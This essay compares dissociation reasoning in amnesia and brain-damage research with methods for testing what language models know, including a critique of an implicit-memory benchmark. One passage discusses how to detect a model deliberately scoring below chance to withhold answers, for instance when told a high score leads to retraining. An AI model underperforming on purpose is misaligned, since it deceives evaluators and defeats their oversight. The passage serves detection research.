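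We can tell the cases apart by plotting each patient's scores, with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical axis. The two patients are at (60, 20) and (65, 90), and a rising curve can pass through both. If a third patient is at (80, 50), no curve that only rises or only falls can pass through all three points, because B rises and then falls as A increases. At least two quantities must therefore differ between the patients.

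State-trace analysis is based on this kind of plot and dates to Bamber in 1979, according to *State-trace analysis*. Dunn and Kirsner called the three-point pattern a reversed association, and Kadlec and van Rooij credit them with showing that it is enough to infer at least two processes. These need not be two memory systems, because the second quantity could be something like motivation or eyesight.

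### Opposite deficits in one network

Brain damage can affect a person's ability to read concrete and abstract words differently. Bullinaria describes a patient, CAV, who could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, and another, PW, who could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. A natural inference is that the brain has a separate module for each kind of word.

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced opposite deficits like these by damaging an artificial network that had no such modules. The network learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, which it represented as a set of features. Concrete words had more features. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that, for these words, the network therefore made better use of the connections that clean up a rough meaning and depended less on the connections from the spelling. Damage to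 the spelling connections mainly hurt abstract words, and damage to the clean-up connections mainly hurt concrete ones.

Bullinaria sees the disagreement as largely verbal, since Plaut damaged two different places that someone could call modules. But Malharin and colleagues point out that random damage to either place could produce either deficit. They repeated the experiment in a simpler network, using ten copies of each of ten trained networks as 100 simulated patients. When they removed connections between spelling and meaning, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer produced deficits only for concrete words, so even this simple network had developed some division of labor.

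Among 100 simulated patients, a few will fall on the unusual side by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that some double dissociations are just the two tails of a bell curve. The same could happen with real patients, because the most extreme ones become famous. A large, clean double dissociation is harder to get this way. Bullinaria could produce one in a network without modules only by carefully balancing how common and how regular the words were, and by using two types of damage.

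### One memory signal for recognition and priming

Berry and colleagues applied a similar argument to memory. In their model, each item has a single memory strength $f$, which is higher on average for items a person has studied. Recognition and priming both depend on it, but each adds its own random noise:

$$\text{recognition} = f + e_r \qquad\qquad \text{priming} = f + e_p$$

Priming is usually noisier than recognition. Suppose studying raises memory strength by 3 units in healthy people and 1 unit in patients, and that strength has a standard deviation of 1. If the recognition noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the priming noise has a standard deviation of 5, recognition falls from a d′ of 2.1 in healthy people to 0.7 in patients, while priming falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A small study would easily detect the drop in recognition but could miss the drop in priming, and researchers might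 then report that amnesia spares priming.

The model also explains priming for items that people fail to recognize. Among items that fall below the criterion for "old", studied items are still stronger, on average, than new ones.

Berry, Kessels and colleagues, in *A Single-System Model Predicts Recognition Memory and Repetition Priming in Amnesia*, tested this on 24 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often caused by alcoholism, and 24 controls. Participants saw pictures of objects and later tried to identify old and new objects from fragments that filled in over ten steps. The patients' d′ for recognition was 1.00, compared with 2.64 for the controls. The patients identified old objects 0.35 steps earlier than new ones, compared with 0.68 steps for the controls. The model had predicted that priming would also be impaired, but much less than recognition. The evidence for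 the priming deficit is thin, though, because it was significant only on a one-sided test.

Defenders of separate memory systems can point to the most severe cases of amnesia. *Intact conceptual priming in the absence of declarative memory* (2004) reports on five patients who did tasks such as studying the word "lemon" and later judging whether a lemon is a type of fruit. All five had normal priming, but the two with the worst amnesia recognized the words no better than chance. Berry and colleagues' model can come close to such results if they assume that memory strength and the response criterion vary more in amnesia. They acknowledge, however, that patients with normal priming and no recognition at all are a particular challenge. Three of their own patients recognized objects at or near chance, yet showed more priming than the model predicted.

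Reber (2012) adds that researchers spent about 20 years identifying kinds of learning that do not depend on the medial temporal lobe. The one-system model shows that many ordinary dissociations are poor evidence for separate systems, but it explains patients with extreme dissociations less well.

### Knowledge and output subspaces

Some researchers describe one set of directions in a model's hidden states as its knowledge and another as its output. If steering along the output direction changes the answers but not a knowledge probe's readings, the result is only a single dissociation. Opposite effects from two directions would be stronger evidence, but Plaut's network produced opposite effects too. The two directions can also overlap heavily, as they did in Xiros and colleagues' study. Chater argues in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that double dissociations are possible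 even when two tasks use almost entirely the same mechanisms.

Researchers can damage the same model in many ways and restore it each time, which they cannot do with patients. This makes a state-trace plot easy to produce. Suppose a model is 90% accurate both at reporting whether a conclusion is valid and at naming a fruit or a metal depending on validity. Weakening the output direction lowers the reports to 60% and leaves the fruit-or-metal choices at 90%. Weakening the knowledge direction lowers both to 70%. One quantity cannot explain all three points, because reports improve and choices worsen from the first damaged version to the second, while both improve from the second to the undamaged model.

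Such a result would show that reporting validity and acting on it can vary independently in that model, but not that the model keeps its knowledge in a separate store. A researcher who tries hundreds of directions will find some with opposite effects by chance, so the plot should exclude any questions used to choose the directions.

### Whether the subject is trying

Researchers who study blindsight and amnesia generally assume that their patients are trying their best. Clinicians who examine people for a lawsuit or a criminal trial can't assume this, so they use symptom validity testing. Suppose a man claims that he can no longer remember anything new. The examiner shows him 100 objects, then 100 pairs that each contain one of those objects and a new one, and asks which he saw before. If he has no memory of the objects, he will get about 50 right by guessing. If he remembers them and wants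 to look impaired, he may choose the wrong object more often than he would by guessing.

If he gets 35 right, the chance of a score that low from guessing is

$$P(X \le 35) = \sum_{k=0}^{35} \binom{100}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0018$$

or about one in 570. (Guessing gives 50 on average with a standard deviation of 5, so 35 is three standard deviations too low.) He could hardly have avoided the right objects so often without recognizing some of them.

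On a test of 100 two-choice questions, a score near 50 doesn't show that someone's memory loss is real, because they may have aimed for that score. Someone who guesses would get 41 or fewer right less than 5% of the time, so an examiner might treat a score of 41 or below as evidence of faking. But a person who remembers everything and answers correctly only 45% of the time would score that low in only about a quarter of tests, so the examiner would usually miss them.

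For a language model, a score of 35 is harder to interpret. If A is the right option on 65 of the 100 questions and the model always answers B, it gets 35 right without knowing anything. Making A and B correct equally often fixes this, since a model that always gives the same letter then scores 50. But the model might prefer longer or more familiar options, and those may happen to be wrong more often than right. People have this problem with general-knowledge questions too. For example, some think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Examiners therefore prefer material on which a person without the memory would have no preference.

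The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the 100 questions are ten questions in ten wordings each, and the model gives the same answer to every wording. Then it has made only ten guesses, and it will score 30 or lower about 17% of the time.

If a model still scores below chance after researchers have dealt with these problems, it probably has information about the right answers, but it isn't necessarily withholding them. The model that ranked nearly all pairs the wrong way round when "B" meant valid had plenty of information about validity, and the labels probably caused the reversal. Researchers could test for withholding by asking the same questions with and without a reason to fail, such as a prompt saying that a high score will lead to retraining. If the score fell below chance only when the model had a reason to fail, that would be much better evidence of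 withholding than a low score alone.

The concept of sincerity may also not apply to some model outputs. When reports of tip-of-the-tongue states are hundreds of times as common in one model family as in another, the difference may come from how the models were trained to phrase answers, without any attempt to inform or mislead.

### How many attempts count

A person who fails to recall a name can try again, but by then they may remember their earlier answer, be tired, or have thought of something new. A researcher can run a model a thousand times from exactly the same starting point, with no effect from earlier runs.

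Whether a model "cannot recall" something therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Chance of the right answer on each attempt | Appears at least once in 20 attempts | Appears at least once in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% |

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of eliciting the answer, researchers who make 20 attempts would usually conclude that the answer is inaccessible, though they would almost always find it with 1,000.

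More attempts also make it more likely that a model will give the right answer by chance. If a question asks for a year and 50 years are plausible, a model that chooses among them at random will produce each one, including the right one, about 20 times in 1,000 attempts. The right answer is therefore evidence of memory only if it appears more often than comparable wrong ones.

Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer 30% of the time, each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, and other answers the remaining 10%. If the model always picks the most likely token, it is right every time. If it samples 20 answers, at least one will almost certainly be right. But under Calderon and colleagues' rule, which requires more than half of the answers to a question to be correct, the model will usually count as not knowing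 the fact.

The choice of prompt creates the same difficulty. A model that guesses among four options has a 25% chance of being right with any one prompt. If a researcher tries 20 prompts and the guesses are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one prompt will produce the right answer. Researchers who want to use the best prompt should choose it on one set of questions and test it on another.

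Written reasoning recovered many of the facts that models in Calderon and colleagues' study had encoded but could not state directly. An experimenter can't stop a person from thinking before they answer, but a model that has to answer in its first token gets only one pass through its layers. Its failure is closer to that of a person who must answer instantly. Researchers who claim that a model can't recall a fact should report how many attempts it had, the decoding method, the prompts and whether it could reason first.

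### Priming tests for models

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 300 tests based on three kinds of implicit memory in people. In each test conversation, the model learns something, deals with a distraction and then faces a new task, and only its first response to that task counts. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with 65.3%, followed by Qwen3-32B with 64.1% and GPT-5 with 63.0%. Stronger models have come out since.

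In the tests of procedural memory, or memory for skills, the model is given an unusual rule, such as putting a command's destination before its source. It then has to apply the rule after 10 to 15 exchanges about similar but misleading material. In the tests of classical conditioning, or learning to connect a signal with what follows it, a tool might fail whenever the user asks to "run diagnostics". After some unrelated conversation, the user asks again, and the model should choose a different tool or give a warning.

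The priming tests compare two conversations. One contains a vivid passage on a theme such as the deep sea, and the other contains a dry passage on something like library classification. The same creative request follows in both, such as suggesting names for data compression software. Another language model then rates from 0 to 100 how much the vivid theme influenced the names.

The overall score is the plain average of two accuracies and this priming score, which makes the 66% ceiling hard to interpret. A priming score of 45 to 60 already counts as "strong" influence, yet a model with perfect accuracy on the other two kinds of test and a priming score of 50 would get only 83% overall. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 73% on the two accuracies, but its priming score of 49.9 lowered its overall score to 65.3%. Qin and colleagues report that five doctoral students scored 100% on everything, which is puzzling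 for priming because the highest band on the scale ends at 95.

Priming is evidence of implicit memory in an amnesic patient because the patient can no longer see the list and can't recollect it. In these tests, the vivid passage is still in the prompt when the model generates names, and the model can attend to it directly. A sea-themed name shows that earlier text influenced later text, which is how language models normally work. The benchmark also has no matching explicit test, such as asking what the passage was about. A model could probably answer that easily, and if so, its memory of the passage would be unlike an amnesic patient's.

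A low priming score is also hard to interpret. When the task is about data compression and the passage is about the sea, a model that ignores the passage may just be doing the task well. Models with stronger priming tended to violate the task's requirements more often (a correlation of 0.63). All 17 models scored between 42 and 52, so the test hardly distinguishes a small Llama model from GPT-5.

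The distraction also affects models differently than it affects people. Average accuracy on the procedural tests fell from 58.4% to 50.1% as the distraction grew from about 200 to 500 tokens, then stayed near 50% at 2,000. A person's memory would probably have kept fading. The similar material seems to have misled the models, even though the original rule was still in the prompt.

Models scored far lower on tests of suppressing a habit (17.6%) than on tests of adopting a preference (75.0%). Qin and colleagues suggest that models have trouble learning from negative feedback. But in their sample conversation, the assistant uses the failing tool again after each error. A model trained to continue text may repeat that pattern even if it has registered every failure.

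In some of the failures, the model seems not to have noticed that earlier information was relevant. When the researchers stored the connection between signal and failure in an external memory for Qwen2.5-7B, its conditioning score rose from 35.7% to 76.0%. The large gain from this reminder suggests that the test depends partly on explicit information.

Qin and colleagues also conclude that the kinds of test involve distinct mechanisms, because models good at one are often bad at another. Their best evidence is MEM1, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B with its own way of managing memory. MEM1 scored 27.0% on the procedural tests, where the original model scored 50.7%, but 63.0% on conditioning, where the original scored 35.7%. With 100 tests of each kind, both differences are more than three standard errors. A single ability that improved both scores could not have moved them in opposite directions.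 But as with patients, the second factor needn't be another kind of memory. MEM1 may be more cautious, which would help it avoid tools that fail but make it worse at following strange rules.

A closer parallel to amnesia would leave the studied words out of the prompt. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a list of words, leave another copy untrained, and have both complete stems such as MOT, using Graf, Squire and Mandler's instructions to give either the first word that comes to mind or a word from the list. If the trained copy wrote "motel" more often than the other under the first instruction but could not identify the words it had studied, its results would match the patients'. Even then, the explanation could differ, because an amnesic patient has lost the ability to remember studying a list, whereas training may never have given the model any record of having studied one.
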